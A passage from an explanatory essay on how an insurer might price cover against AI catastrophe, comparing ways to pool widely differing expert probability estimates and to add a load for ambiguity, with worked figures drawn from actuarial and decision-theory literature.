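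This advantage is smaller than it seems. The experts who thought a catastrophe more likely also thought the bad test result slightly more likely, so they deserve a little more weight once it occurs. If the premium setter adjusts the weights this way, the arithmetic mean is 4.35% in either order.

A more intuitive argument is that arithmetic averaging wastes information from experts who give very low estimates. If the panel's lowest estimate fell from 0.001% to one in a billion, the arithmetic expected loss would fall by only $20,000, to $222.2 million, while the geometric expected loss would fall from $10 million to $1.6 million. An expert who gives such an extreme figure may have good reason to. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same unfolding events but stop watching at different times. The better-informed experts tended to give more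 extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds worked better than averaging probabilities.

But a very low estimate doesn't always have more evidence behind it than a higher one. The essay gives the example of a particular sequence of 20 coin flips. One expert gives it a probability of about one in a million, which anyone would give for a fair coin. Another says 10%, and so is claiming to know something remarkable about the flips. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 0.001% may have studied the safeguards closely, or may just be assuming that disasters of this size almost never happen.

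Geometric averaging also lets one careless low answer pull the pooled probability far down. If one of five experts says zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever the other four say.

Using the geometric mean is most reasonable if all the experts are estimating the same probability, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But even then, an expected loss of $10 million is too low. The scatter of the five estimates suggests that their geometric mean could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If the true probability is five times higher, the insurer's average claims rise by $40 million a year, but if it is five times lower, they fall by only $8 million. If the experts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is 0.38% and the expected loss is $38 million.

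The forecasting evidence slightly favours averaging log odds. On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average squared error was 0.116 for averaged log odds, 0.121 for medians and 0.122 for averaged probabilities, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. However, the data covered only forecasts between 1% and 99%, and three of the panel's five estimates are below that range. Squared error is also a poor test for rare events. If nothing happens, a forecast of 2.22% has a squared error of 0.0005, compared with 0.000001 for a forecast of 0.1%. Hundreds of uneventful questions would hardly separate the two methods, even though one would produce a price 22 times as high.

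### When experts have separate evidence

Both kinds of average fall between the highest and lowest estimates, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares two cases in which two experts each report a probability of two thirds. If both have seen the same evidence, the pooled answer should also be two thirds. But if they started from 50% and each has separate evidence, their combined evidence justifies 80%.

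Forecasters try to allow for this by extremising, or moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes averaging log odds and then extremising as a state-of-the-art method, and recommends extremising more when the experts' information overlaps less. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers a partial explanation for the success of extremising. Under that paper's assumptions, extremising slightly is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to worsen it.

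Extremising is dangerous for an insurer because it lowers the price whenever the probability of a catastrophe is below 50%, which it nearly always is. A common version raises the pooled odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, the panel's expected loss falls from $10.2 million to about $330,000.

Separate evidence can also justify a higher price. Suppose two engineers both start from a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. Each finds a different fault in the system, and each fault alone would raise the probability to 1%. Together the faults justify about 9%, but extremising would push the estimate below 1% because it moves estimates away from 50%. The combined estimate should depend on how far the evidence has moved the experts from their starting point, which for rare events is far below 50%.

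Dietrich and List propose multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them when each expert's information is private. The simplest version assumes that the experts share no background knowledge and so start by treating every outcome as equally likely. With the panel's estimates, this version would give a price of about a thousandth of a cent for $10 billion of cover, because it treats each low estimate as new evidence against a catastrophe. Dietrich and List don't recommend it for a case like this. They associate shared information with groups that have discussed the question, as the tournament's teams had and as experts in a Delphi survey do. AI experts also see most of the same test results and incident reports, so a premium setter has little reason to extremise their estimates.

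### Medians, trimming and the highest estimate

A median keeps a single absurd answer from distorting the price. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one reader imagines asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a cheap ticket seem worth buying.

Another reader replies with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimate on the sequence's length and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same as in the lottery case, so no formula that uses only the estimates can get both cases right.

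Median forecasts of AI progress have a fairly good record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on several standard tests of AI systems. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But the median was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking skills and would matter most to an insurer covering cyberattacks.

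A median is a poor basis for pricing because it ignores how high the high estimates are. The panel's median would be 0.1% whether the top two experts said 0.2% and 0.3% or 50% and 90%. Engineers have argued for years about whether to use the median or the mean. Finland's nuclear regulator uses the median estimate of earthquake hazard when it sets design standards, as Mäntyniemi and colleagues explain, while *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that the mean is always better if a decision requires one number. A regulator can compensate for a low hazard estimate by demanding protection against rarer earthquakes, and Finland's standard already uses a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. An insurer that sets its premium by the median has no similar way to make up for a low estimate when claims arrive.

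A better response to an extreme estimate is to find out where it came from. In the mid-1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute separately estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. According to the National Research Council, the two studies ranked the plants similarly, but the laboratory's hazard estimates were consistently higher, and the gap was often widest between the means. The council pointed out that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones dominate the arithmetic average. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* traces part of the problem to one expert, LLNL-AE5, who dominated some of the laboratory's results, and concludes that the laboratory's mean may not have been realistic.

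The laboratory's researchers eventually found that the two studies differed in how they obtained the experts' judgements. Once they allowed for this, the gap shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. Switching from means to medians would have hidden much of the disagreement without explaining it. Disagreement about AI may not shrink as much, since the tournament's forecasters stayed far apart after months of discussion. But it is still worth asking the expert who said 10% to explain the number before averaging it or throwing it out.

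### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts are better forecasters than others, their estimates should get more weight. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that someone combining forecasts can learn the weights over repeated forecasts and do nearly as well as the best fixed weights would have. This requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which a premium setter can get for small AI incidents but not for $10 billion catastrophes.

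Companies that model natural disasters have a similar problem. They often run several models and average the results, giving more weight to those that best reproduce past events. Bradley has four objections to this:

- Averaging makes sense only under narrow conditions, such as when the models have similar structures, and catastrophe models often don't.
- The most damaging events are so rare that past data barely distinguish good models from bad ones.
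- There are so many ways to score models that almost any reasonable answer would come out best under one of them.
- Different companies' averages still disagree, so the insurer is left with a range anyway.

The first objection matters least when calculating an expected loss. An insurer can average two incompatible models if it thinks either might be right, just as it can average the outcomes of a coin toss. But it needs a probability for each model, and the second and third objections give reason to doubt that the data can provide one. Those two objections apply even more strongly to AI, where there are no past catastrophes for a model to reproduce.

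Bradley also considers using only the models that are reliable enough or close enough to the best one, but warns that the cut-off may be ad hoc. If the premium setter keeps only the panel's estimates within a factor of 10 of the median, three experts remain, and the arithmetic mean of their estimates gives an expected loss of $37 million. A factor of 100 keeps all five experts and raises the expected loss to $222 million, and neither factor is obviously more sensible.

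A premium setter might instead judge experts on their forecasts of AI progress, many of which can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

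These results are a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. They also gave lower probabilities of AI catastrophe in 2022, so giving them less weight would raise the price. But someone can be good at predicting what AI systems will be able to do and bad at predicting whether people will misuse them, whether safeguards will hold, or how much damage a failure would cause. In Todd's scoring, for example, most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly predicted that it wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by now.

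It would be safer to use these records only to judge how likely rapid progress is, because the premium setter would then not have to assume that anyone who was right about mathematics is also right about disasters. The experts in the 2026 survey put the yearly risk of catastrophe until 2030 at 0.018% with slow progress and 0.22% with rapid progress. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise the average risk from 0.06% to 0.14%.

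An expert's confidence doesn't show accuracy the way a track record does. Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half of them could be right. Yet in experiments involving losses, *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) found that people gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty. A premium setter who combines estimates by intuition may do the same, so an expert could influence the price by sounding surer than the evidence justifies.

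### Learning from loss-free years

The premium setter can also reweight the experts as time passes. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 90% under the 10% estimate and 99.999% under the 0.001% estimate, so each such year shifts some weight toward the lower estimates. If all five experts start with equal weight, Bayes' rule gives each a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ after n loss-free years, where p is that expert's estimate. The pooled probability is then the weighted arithmetic mean of the estimates.

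| Loss-free years | Weight of the 10% expert | Weight of the 1% expert | Pooled probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 2.22% | $222 million |
| 5 | 13% | 21% | 1.54% | $154 million |
| 20 | 3% | 21% | 0.55% | $55 million |
| 100 | almost 0% | 11% | 0.14% | $14 million |

The expected loss falls over the first 20 years almost entirely because the 10% expert loses weight. After 20 years, that expert has only 3% of the weight but still accounts for more than half of the expected loss. Twenty loss-free years are barely any help in choosing between the lower estimates. The 0.01% expert is then only 1.02 times as likely to be right as the 0.1% expert, though their prices differ by a factor of ten. It would take about 3,300 loss-free years for the 0.01% expert to become 20 times as likely to be right.

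A single loss has a much larger effect. If the catastrophe happened in the first year, the 10% expert's weight would rise from 20% to 90%, and the expected loss for the following year would be $909 million.

When reweighting the experts' estimates, the premium setter should count only the years after the experts gave them. The experts already knew that no AI catastrophe had happened before then, so counting earlier years would use the same evidence twice. For the same reason, if the experts later lower their estimates because nothing has gone wrong, the premium setter can't adopt the new estimates and also keep the full reweighting.

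The calculation also treats all years as comparable, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose the premium setter counts the latest year in full, the year before as a half, the one before that as a quarter, and so on. Even an endless loss-free record would then count as only two years, and the expected loss would never fall below $192 million. A developer that asked for a large discount after ten loss-free years would have to show that its current systems are no more dangerous than the old ones.

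### Signs of bad pooling

Leaving out each expert in turn and recalculating shows how much the result depends on any one of them. Without the expert who estimated 10%, the arithmetic expected loss falls from $222 million to $28 million. Leaving out any of the others raises it to between $253 million and $278 million. The price therefore depends mostly on one person's estimate, and the premium setter should be able to explain why that person deserves a fifth of the weight.

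The virus example shows that the person may be right, but the check still shows where more work would be useful. The expected loss would fall by $100 million if further questions led the 10% expert to lower their estimate to 5%, but by only $11 million if the other four all halved theirs. A premium setter with a limited budget should spend most of it examining the highest estimate, perhaps by asking other specialists to look for mistakes in its reasoning.

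It is a worse sign if the premium setter chose the method after seeing the result. An insurer eager to sell the policy can cite external Bayesianity and the Metaculus scores to defend the geometric mean, and charge for an expected loss of $10 million. An insurer that would rather not sell can defend the arithmetic mean and charge for $222 million. Since both can cite respectable sources, a reader can't tell from the quality of the argument whether the insurer settled on the price first.

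The premium setter can prevent this by writing down the method, the weights and any rule for excluding experts before seeing the estimates, and by using the same rules for similar policies. If it later has good reason to change them, such as an expert who misread the question, it can publish the price under both the old and the new rules. Readers can then see, for example, that removing one expert cut the expected loss from $222 million to $28 million, and ask what was wrong with that expert's answer.

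## Calculating a load for ambiguity

The arithmetic mean of the panel's five estimates is a 2.22% yearly chance of a $10 billion claim, which gives an expected loss of $222 million a year. The premium setter must then decide how much to add for the experts' disagreement.

The benchmark for measuring that addition is the price the same insurer would charge if everyone agreed on 2.22%. Suppose the insurer has no other business and faces the same 1-in-200 ruin constraint and 10% cost of capital as in the earlier examples. A 2.22% chance of a $10 billion claim exceeds the 0.5% limit, so the insurer must hold the full $10 billion, which costs $1 billion a year. Adding the expected loss of $222 million gives a benchmark of $1.22 billion, which is 5.5 times the expected loss before any ambiguity load.

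### A flat multiplier

The simplest rule is the one that some of the surveyed actuaries wrote on their questionnaires:

premium before capital = m × expected loss

Setting m to 1.25 raises the panel's expected loss from $222 million to $278 million. The ambiguity load is $56 million, and the price including capital is $1.28 billion.

The rule needs only a pooled estimate and a multiplier, but the multiplier doesn't depend on how much the experts disagree. Five experts whose estimates all fell between 2.1% and 2.3% would get the same 25% load as a panel whose estimates differed by a factor of 10,000. The premium setter could use a higher multiplier for wider disagreement, but would then have to invent a scale instead of one number. The choice of pooling method also matters far more than the multiplier. The same 1.25 applied to the geometric mean gives $12.5 million before capital.

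Dietz and Niehörster would keep multipliers only to charge for an insurer's suspicion that the truth is worse than its most pessimistic model, because a formula that uses only the models cannot price that suspicion. For the panel, such a multiplier would cover the chance that the true probability is above 10%. It would not need to cover larger claims, because the policy limit caps them at $10 billion.

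### Pricing on the worst case

A premium setter who doesn't trust any single probability can work with a set of them. Under the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in *Maxmin expected utility*, a decision maker calculates the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set, keeps the lowest result, and chooses the option whose lowest result is best. In symbols, the value of an option f is:

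V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all P in the set

Here u is the utility of each outcome and E_P is the average under probability P. If the insurer cares only about its average profit, the lowest premium it will accept is the highest expected loss that any expert gives. For the panel, that is 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion. The ambiguity load is $778 million, and the price including the charge for capital is $2 billion.

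The other four experts have no effect on this price, which would stay the same even if they all changed their estimates to one in a billion. If a sixth expert joined and said 20%, the price before capital would double to $2 billion a year, a fifth of the policy limit. If instead the 10% expert left, it would fall to $100 million. The rule doesn't require the premium setter to say how likely each expert is to be right, which is attractive when nobody knows, but it makes the choice of experts extremely important. Bradley warns that many rules of this kind produce commercially unviable premiums when the range of estimates is wide.

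### Weighing the worst case against the best

Dietz and Walker propose a milder rule, known as α-maxmin, which applies the caution only to capital. The insurer holds the smallest amount of capital x for which:

α × (highest estimate of the chance that losses exceed x) + (1 − α) × (lowest estimate of that chance) ≤ θ

θ is the highest acceptable chance of ruin, here 0.5%. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, represents the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. At α = 1 the insurer sets its capital by the most pessimistic model alone, and at α = 0 by the most optimistic one. The premium is then the average expected loss plus the cost of the capital.

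In simple cases, Dietz and Walker can isolate the ambiguity load exactly. Suppose the insurer's models agree on how much losses vary from year to year but not on the average loss, which is equally likely to be anywhere within a range. Suppose also that the models that are gloomiest about the new contract are gloomiest about the insurer's other business. Their result then simplifies to:

ambiguity load = (2α − 1) × y/(1 + y) × half the width of the range

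As before, y is the yearly cost of capital. If the average loss could be anywhere from $100 million to $300 million and y is 10%, the load is $9.1 million at α = 1. The load is zero at α = 0.5 because the models in this case are spread evenly on both sides of the average. Below 0.5, it becomes a discount.

One of the panel's estimates is far above the rest. The claim is all or nothing, so holding any amount below $10 billion leaves the chance of ruin unchanged. Applying the rule therefore only requires comparing α × 10% + (1 − α) × 0.001% with 0.5%. The two are equal when α is about 0.05. Below that value, the insurer holds no capital and charges $222 million, while above it the insurer holds $10 billion and charges $1.22 billion.

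A second version of the rule averages losses instead of probabilities, and the difference is large. Dietz and Niehörster print the formula above, which averages probabilities, but they describe averaging losses in the next sentence. The insurer finds the loss that has a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded under each model, then holds capital equal to a weighted average of the highest and lowest of these losses. The worked cases in Dietz and Walker also average losses. For the panel, the 1-in-200 loss is $10 billion according to the two experts with the highest estimates and zero according to the other three, so the insurer holds α × $10 billion.

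| α | Capital if the insurer averages probabilities | Premium | Capital if it averages losses | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $222 million | none | $222 million |
| 0.04 | none | $222 million | $0.4 billion | $262 million |
| 0.06 | $10 billion | $1.22 billion | $0.6 billion | $282 million |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $1.22 billion | $5 billion | $722 million |
| 1 | $10 billion | $1.22 billion | $10 billion | $1.22 billion |

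None of these premiums is above the $1.22 billion benchmark. Above the jump, an insurer that averages probabilities charges what it would if all the experts agreed on 2.22%, so it adds no load for ambiguity. Below the jump, it charges $1 billion less because the experts disagree. An insurer that averages losses gives a discount at every α except 1. At α = 0.5, it would hold $5 billion against a claim of $10 billion. That is too little to prevent ruin if either of the two experts with the highest estimates is right, and it is unnecessary if any of the others is right.

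Dropping the expert who estimated 10% lowers the price by 16% but raises the ambiguity load from zero to $1 billion. The other four estimates average 0.28%, which is within the limit, so if the experts had all agreed on 0.28%, the insurer would hold no capital and charge $28 million. But they disagree, and with α at 0.5 and the probabilities averaged, the weighted chance of ruin is 0.5005%. That is just over the limit, so the insurer must hold $10 billion and charge $1.03 billion. If α were 0.49, the load would still be zero.

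These jumps come mostly from assuming that the claim is all or nothing. If a catastrophe could instead cause a claim of any size up to $10 billion, with every size equally likely, the expected loss would fall to $111 million. With the panel agreed on a probability of 2.22%, the insurer would need $7.75 billion of capital and would charge $886 million. When the panel disagrees and the insurer averages probabilities, the price rises to $1.01 billion at α = 0.5 and $1.06 billion at α = 1. The ambiguity loads are then $125 million and $175 million respectively, which is a more believable response to disagreement. Averaging losses at α = 0.5 still produces a discount, because the price is $586 million.

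With either kind of claim, α = 0.5 isn't neutral for this panel if the insurer averages probabilities, because it gives the 10% expert half the weight instead of the fifth that expert has in the pooled estimate. An α of about 0.22 reproduces the panel's average of 2.22%.

### Hurricanes in Florida and Dominica

Dietz and Niehörster tested the α-maxmin rule on two sets of hurricane models. For about five million homes in Florida, 15 models gave different frequencies of hurricanes, and a single risk model turned each frequency into losses. For 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica, six models used the same hurricane frequencies but made different assumptions about how well the homes would withstand the wind. The insurer again had no other business, and its ruin constraint and cost of capital were the same as before.

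| | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected loss | $3.8 billion | $184,516 |
| Premium under the cheapest single model | $8.8 billion | $469,580 |
| Premium under the dearest single model | $16.3 billion | about $1.4 million |
| α-maxmin premium, α = 0.5 | $11.3 billion | $934,322 |
| α-maxmin premium, α = 1 | $13.6 billion | $1,332,091 |

Raising α from 0.5 to 1 increases the premium by 20% in Florida and 43% in Dominica. The effect is larger in Dominica because one of the six models treats the homes as having no wind protection and produces far higher losses than the others. Even at α = 1, the Florida premium is below the $16.3 billion calculated from the most pessimistic model alone, because the insurer still averages the expected loss over all 15 models.

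A stricter ruin constraint doesn't necessarily make attitudes to ambiguity more important. When Dietz and Niehörster required enough capital for a 1-in-500 loss in Florida, every premium rose, but moving α from 0.5 to 1 added only 16%. The 15 models' estimates of the 1-in-500 loss happened to differ slightly less than their estimates of the 1-in-200 loss.

They also removed the Florida models one at a time. The premium barely changed unless the missing model had the highest or the lowest 1-in-200 loss. An insurer would still need the other models, because two models alone gave a poor estimate of the expected loss. Likewise, if the premium setter kept only the panel's 0.001% and 10% experts, its estimate of the expected loss would rise from $222 million to $500 million.

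The study is a good demonstration that an insurer can calculate an ambiguity load from real models. But its estimates differ too little to show how the rule behaves when experts' estimates are orders of magnitude apart. The highest Florida premium is less than twice the lowest, and the highest Dominican premium is about three times the lowest.

### Blending the models

Many insurers don't use a rule for ambiguity at all. They blend several catastrophe models into one and then price as if the result were agreed. Calder, Couper and Lo (2013), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, describe two ways to do this:

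- Frequency blending averages the probabilities that the models give for the same loss. If one model gives a 1% chance of losing more than $200 million and another gives 2%, the blend gives 1.5%.
- Severity blending averages the losses that the models give for the same probability. If the 1-in-100 loss is $200 million in one model and $300 million in the other, the blend gives $250 million.

Frequency and severity blending give the same expected loss but usually different capital. The capital figures match only if the models agree completely or their probabilities fall equally fast as losses grow. On the panel, frequency blending gives a 2.22% probability of loss, $10 billion of capital and a price of $1.22 billion. Severity blending averages two 1-in-200 losses of $10 billion with three of zero, which gives $4 billion of capital and a price of $622 million. Calder and colleagues warn that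 a "50-50" blend could use either arithmetic or geometric averages. A geometric frequency blend of the panel gives a 0.1% probability of loss, no capital and a price of $10 million.

Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending when an insurer needs to add up its exposure to catastrophes. This method keeps a list of simulated events, so the insurer can see which policies a single event would hit. Severity blending discards that information. An insurer covering several AI developers would want the list, because one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from all of them.

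Mao (2015) reports in *Catastrophe Model Blending* that when an insurer submits several models, the rating agency AM Best starts from a straight average and accepts unequal weights if there is evidence for them. Mao lists subjectivity among the challenges of blending and warns that blending can create a false sense of security, since the uncertainty about the models remains.

Dietz and Niehörster compared both blends with their own rule, giving every model equal weight. An insurer using frequency blending would have had to multiply its premium by about 1.15 in Florida and 1.3 in Dominica to match the rule's premium at α = 0.5. With severity blending, the multipliers were 1.08 and 1.09. Dietz and Niehörster conclude that blending can imply low aversion to ambiguity, or even a liking for it.

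The main reason is that α = 0.5 gives the most pessimistic model half the weight, while equal weighting gives it one fifteenth in Florida and one sixth in Dominica. When Dietz and Niehörster removed the most pessimistic Florida model, severity blending gave $10.11 billion, slightly more than the $10.07 billion at α = 0.5, but frequency blending gave $9.3 billion. In Dominica, severity blending matched α = 0.5 once the no-protection model had 28% of the weight, while frequency blending matched it only at 69%.

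The 69% figure also suggests which version of the α-maxmin rule Dietz and Niehörster used. If they had averaged probabilities, as their printed formula does, frequency blending would have matched α = 0.5 with at most 50% of the weight on the no-protection model. At 50%, that model's probabilities count for half in both methods. The other half comes from the most optimistic model in the formula, and from models at least as pessimistic as that one in frequency blending. Since frequency blending needed 69%, they probably averaged losses.

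"Low aversion" is also somewhat misleading, because the term is accurate only if α = 0.5 is neutral, and Dietz and Niehörster acknowledge that this isn't generally true when the models are lopsided. An insurer that believes its weights and uses frequency blending is indifferent to ambiguity, because it treats doubt about the models like any other uncertainty. The comparison does show that an insurer can't rely on blending to produce an ambiguity load, and has to add one separately if it wants one.

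### Smooth ambiguity

The α-maxmin rule uses only the highest and lowest estimates to set capital. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all of them. Their decision maker gives each probability model a weight, calculates the expected utility of an option under each model, and then passes those results through a second function, φ, before averaging them:

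V(f) = Σ μᵢ × φ(Eᵢ[u(f)])

μᵢ is the weight on model i, and φ represents the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the decision maker is neutral. If φ flattens out as results improve, a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally good result under another, so the decision maker is averse to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues emphasise that this separates beliefs, which are in the weights, from attitude, which is in φ.

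To get a premium, the insurer looks for the price at which selling the policy is just as good as not selling it. Suppose it cares only about average profit under each model, and φ has the convenient form φ(x) = −e^(−x/k). The premium before capital is then:

p = k × ln(Σ μᵢ × e^(Lᵢ/k))

Lᵢ is the expected loss according to expert i, and k is an amount of money that measures tolerance of ambiguity, so a smaller k means more aversion to it. With k at $1 billion and equal weights, the 10% expert contributes e¹, or 2.72, the 1% expert contributes 1.11, and the others contribute slightly more than 1 each. The average is 1.367, and its natural logarithm is 0.313. Multiplying that by k gives a premium of $313 million.

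| Tolerance, k | Premium before capital | Ambiguity load |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $230 million | $8 million |
| $1 billion | $313 million | $90 million |
| $200 million | $684 million | $462 million |
| $100 million | $839 million | $617 million |

The premium approaches the worst-case rule's $1 billion as k falls towards zero, and the expected loss as k grows. Under the smooth rule, unlike α-maxmin, the premium has no sudden jumps, and every expert's estimate affects it. Adding the cost of capital leaves the ambiguity load unchanged but raises each premium by $1 billion, because the average probability is still over the ruin limit.

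The price depends on the weights as much as on k. With k at $1 billion, cutting the 10% expert's weight from 20% to 5% and splitting the rest equally among the other experts lowers the premium from $313 million to $108 million. A premium setter with no good reason to prefer 20% to 5% will not get a reliable price from this rule, however carefully they choose k.

*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides a foundation for the smooth rule and studies a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. An insurer might believe this about a hazard that stays the same for centuries, but it is much harder to believe about AI catastrophes, because the systems will change long before there are enough comparable years of data. The premium setter can still use the formula, but the weights will remain judgements.

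An insurer might be able to measure its k by pricing a simpler risk. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to a critic of the smooth rule, defends the view that attitudes to ambiguity can be calibrated. Suppose one expert puts the expected loss on a different policy at zero, and another, equally credible, puts it at $200 million. An insurer with a k of $1 billion would charge $105 million before capital, and one with a k of $200 million would charge $124 million. An insurer could therefore name a price for this policy and work back to its k.

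But an underwriter who is unsure whether to say $105 million or $124 million would be choosing between $313 million and $684 million for the panel's risk. Calibration makes the insurer's prices consistent, but a small error in the simple case becomes a large one when the experts disagree more.

### Choosing how much confidence to require

Bradley argues that all rules based on a set of probabilities leave out a necessary step, deciding how large the set should be. A small set gives a precise answer that could easily be wrong, while a large one gives a safer answer that may be too vague or expensive to use. Bradley therefore ranks nested sets by confidence. The smallest contains the best-supported estimates, and each larger set adds less well-supported ones, so the premium setter can be more confident that it covers the truth.

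The evidence should determine the ranking, and the insurer decides how much confidence it needs, which may be more when more is at stake. Once it has chosen a set of probabilities, it calculates a price under each one and charges the highest.

For the individual prices, Bradley suggests a formula common in catastrophe reinsurance, which the actuary Rodney Kreps published in 1990:

price = expected loss + ι × standard deviation of the loss

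ι is a risk factor that reflects the ruin constraint, the cost of capital and how the new contract fits with the insurer's other business. For an all-or-nothing claim of $10 billion with probability p, the standard deviation is $10 billion × √(p(1 − p)). The table uses an invented risk factor of 0.3.

| Experts in the set | Expected loss under the highest estimate | Standard deviation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
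| 0.1% only | $10 million | $316 million | $105 million |
| 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% | $100 million | $995 million | $398 million |
| All five | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1.9 billion |

Dropping only the top expert leaves 1% as the highest estimate, so the price falls from $1.9 billion to about $0.4 billion. If the experts had all agreed on 2.22%, the same formula would give a price of $664 million, so the ambiguity load on the full panel is $1.24 billion, the largest that any of these rules has produced. Like the worst-case rule, this one uses only the highest estimate in the set, but Bradley adds a reason for leaving some estimates out.

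For the same reason, an insurer can charge a higher percentage of the limit for a larger policy. It might use only the middle three experts' estimates for a $10 million policy but require all five for a $10 billion one. With the same risk factor, it would charge about 4% of the limit for the small policy and 19% for the large one, although both cover the same event.

The risk factor depends on the insurer as well as the risk. In the version of Kreps's formula that Dietz and Walker give, the factor can't exceed 0.23 if losses follow a bell curve, capital costs 10% and the ruin limit is 1 in 200. For the factor to reach 0.3, capital would have to cost about 13%, and the insurer would need to have either no other business or other losses that always arrive with the new ones. If the insurer already had an unrelated book with a standard deviation of $10 billion, the same calculation would lower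 the factor from 0.3 to 0.044 and the price on the full panel from $1.9 billion to $1.13 billion.

*Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus*, a discussion of Kreps's method, likewise says that a small company may need a very different load from a large one for cover against extreme losses, because the large company can diversify. It adds that an insurer planning to pass the risk to a reinsurer could reasonably base its charge on the cost of the reinsurance.

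The standard deviation is also a poor measure of the capital needed for a rare, all-or-nothing claim. Under the 1% estimate, Kreps's formula adds $298 million to the expected loss, but the insurer needs $10 billion in capital to satisfy the ruin constraint, and holding it costs $1 billion. Bradley also gives a version that uses the capital requirement directly. The price is then $2 billion with the full panel and $1.1 billion without its top expert, so excluding that expert changes the price by a factor of less than two, instead of almost five.

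### What the data cannot supply

The next table gives each rule's ambiguity load for the full panel and the inputs that the premium setter has to choose by judgement. Each load is the price for the panel minus the price for an agreed 2.22% under the same rule.

| Rule | Ambiguity load on the panel | Inputs that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Flat multiplier of 1.25 | $56 million | The multiplier and the pooling weights |
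| Worst case | $778 million | Which estimates belong in the set |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5, averaging probabilities | none | α, the pooling weights, and which extreme estimates to accept |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5, averaging losses | −$500 million | The same |
| Smooth ambiguity, k = $1 billion | $90 million | k and a weight for each expert |
| Bradley's rule with a risk factor of 0.3 | $1.24 billion | The confidence ranking and the confidence required |

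A long record of comparable AI incidents would shift the weights on the experts and might rule out the highest or lowest estimates. But however complete the record, the insurer would still have to choose α, k and the confidence to require, because they describe how it wants to treat the uncertainty that remains.

Dietz and Niehörster know of no direct evidence on the α that insurers use. They suggest that an insurer calculate premiums for several values of α and use the results to decide which attitude to ambiguity it holds. This could help the insurer notice that it had been more or less cautious than it intended. But, as with pooling methods, the insurer could also pick the price first and report the matching α as the reason.

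Competition might determine the value of α instead. In *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 years of competition between six insurers that used the α-maxmin rule and could choose an α of 0, 0.5 or 1. Competition lowered the high premiums that came with greater caution. The researchers argue that no insurer could keep α at 1 in a competitive market, because a rival would choose a lower value and take its customers.

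But the α that survives competition is not necessarily sensible. When every simulated insurer kept α at 0 in an ordinary market, bankruptcies came earliest and were most common. Insurers that could choose α tended to raise it after catastrophes and lower it in quiet periods, even though a quiet period may be weak evidence about the risk. The simulated models also differed by at most a factor of ten, so the results may not hold for disagreement as wide as the panel's.

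A premium setter could also publish several prices. *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty* (Karimi and Shokrollahi, 2026) reports price ranges based on different scenarios. It does so because investors can't fully hedge catastrophe losses by trading other assets, so the market doesn't fix a single correct price. For the panel, a premium setter using Bradley's rule could publish $398 million without the 10% expert and $1.9 billion with that expert. The customer would still pay one price, but would know that $1.5 billion of the higher figure depends on whether one person's estimate belongs in the set.

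## Whether the load is justified or arbitrary

With the same five experts, the pricing rules gave results ranging from a $500 million discount to a $1.24 billion charge. A customer who is quoted one of these prices can fairly ask why it isn't half as much. The insurer could answer that one mistake might affect many policies, that it has to stay solvent, that the evidence is thin, or that the customer may know something it doesn't. Some of these reasons hold even for an insurer that doesn't mind ambiguity, but some don't apply to a single large catastrophe.

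### One mistake in many policies

Suppose an insurer that is indifferent to ambiguity covers the same 1,000 houses and considers a shared claim probability of 0.5% or 2% equally likely. It expects 12.5 claims, as it would if everyone agreed on 1.25%, but its total claims vary much more because any error in the probability applies to every house.

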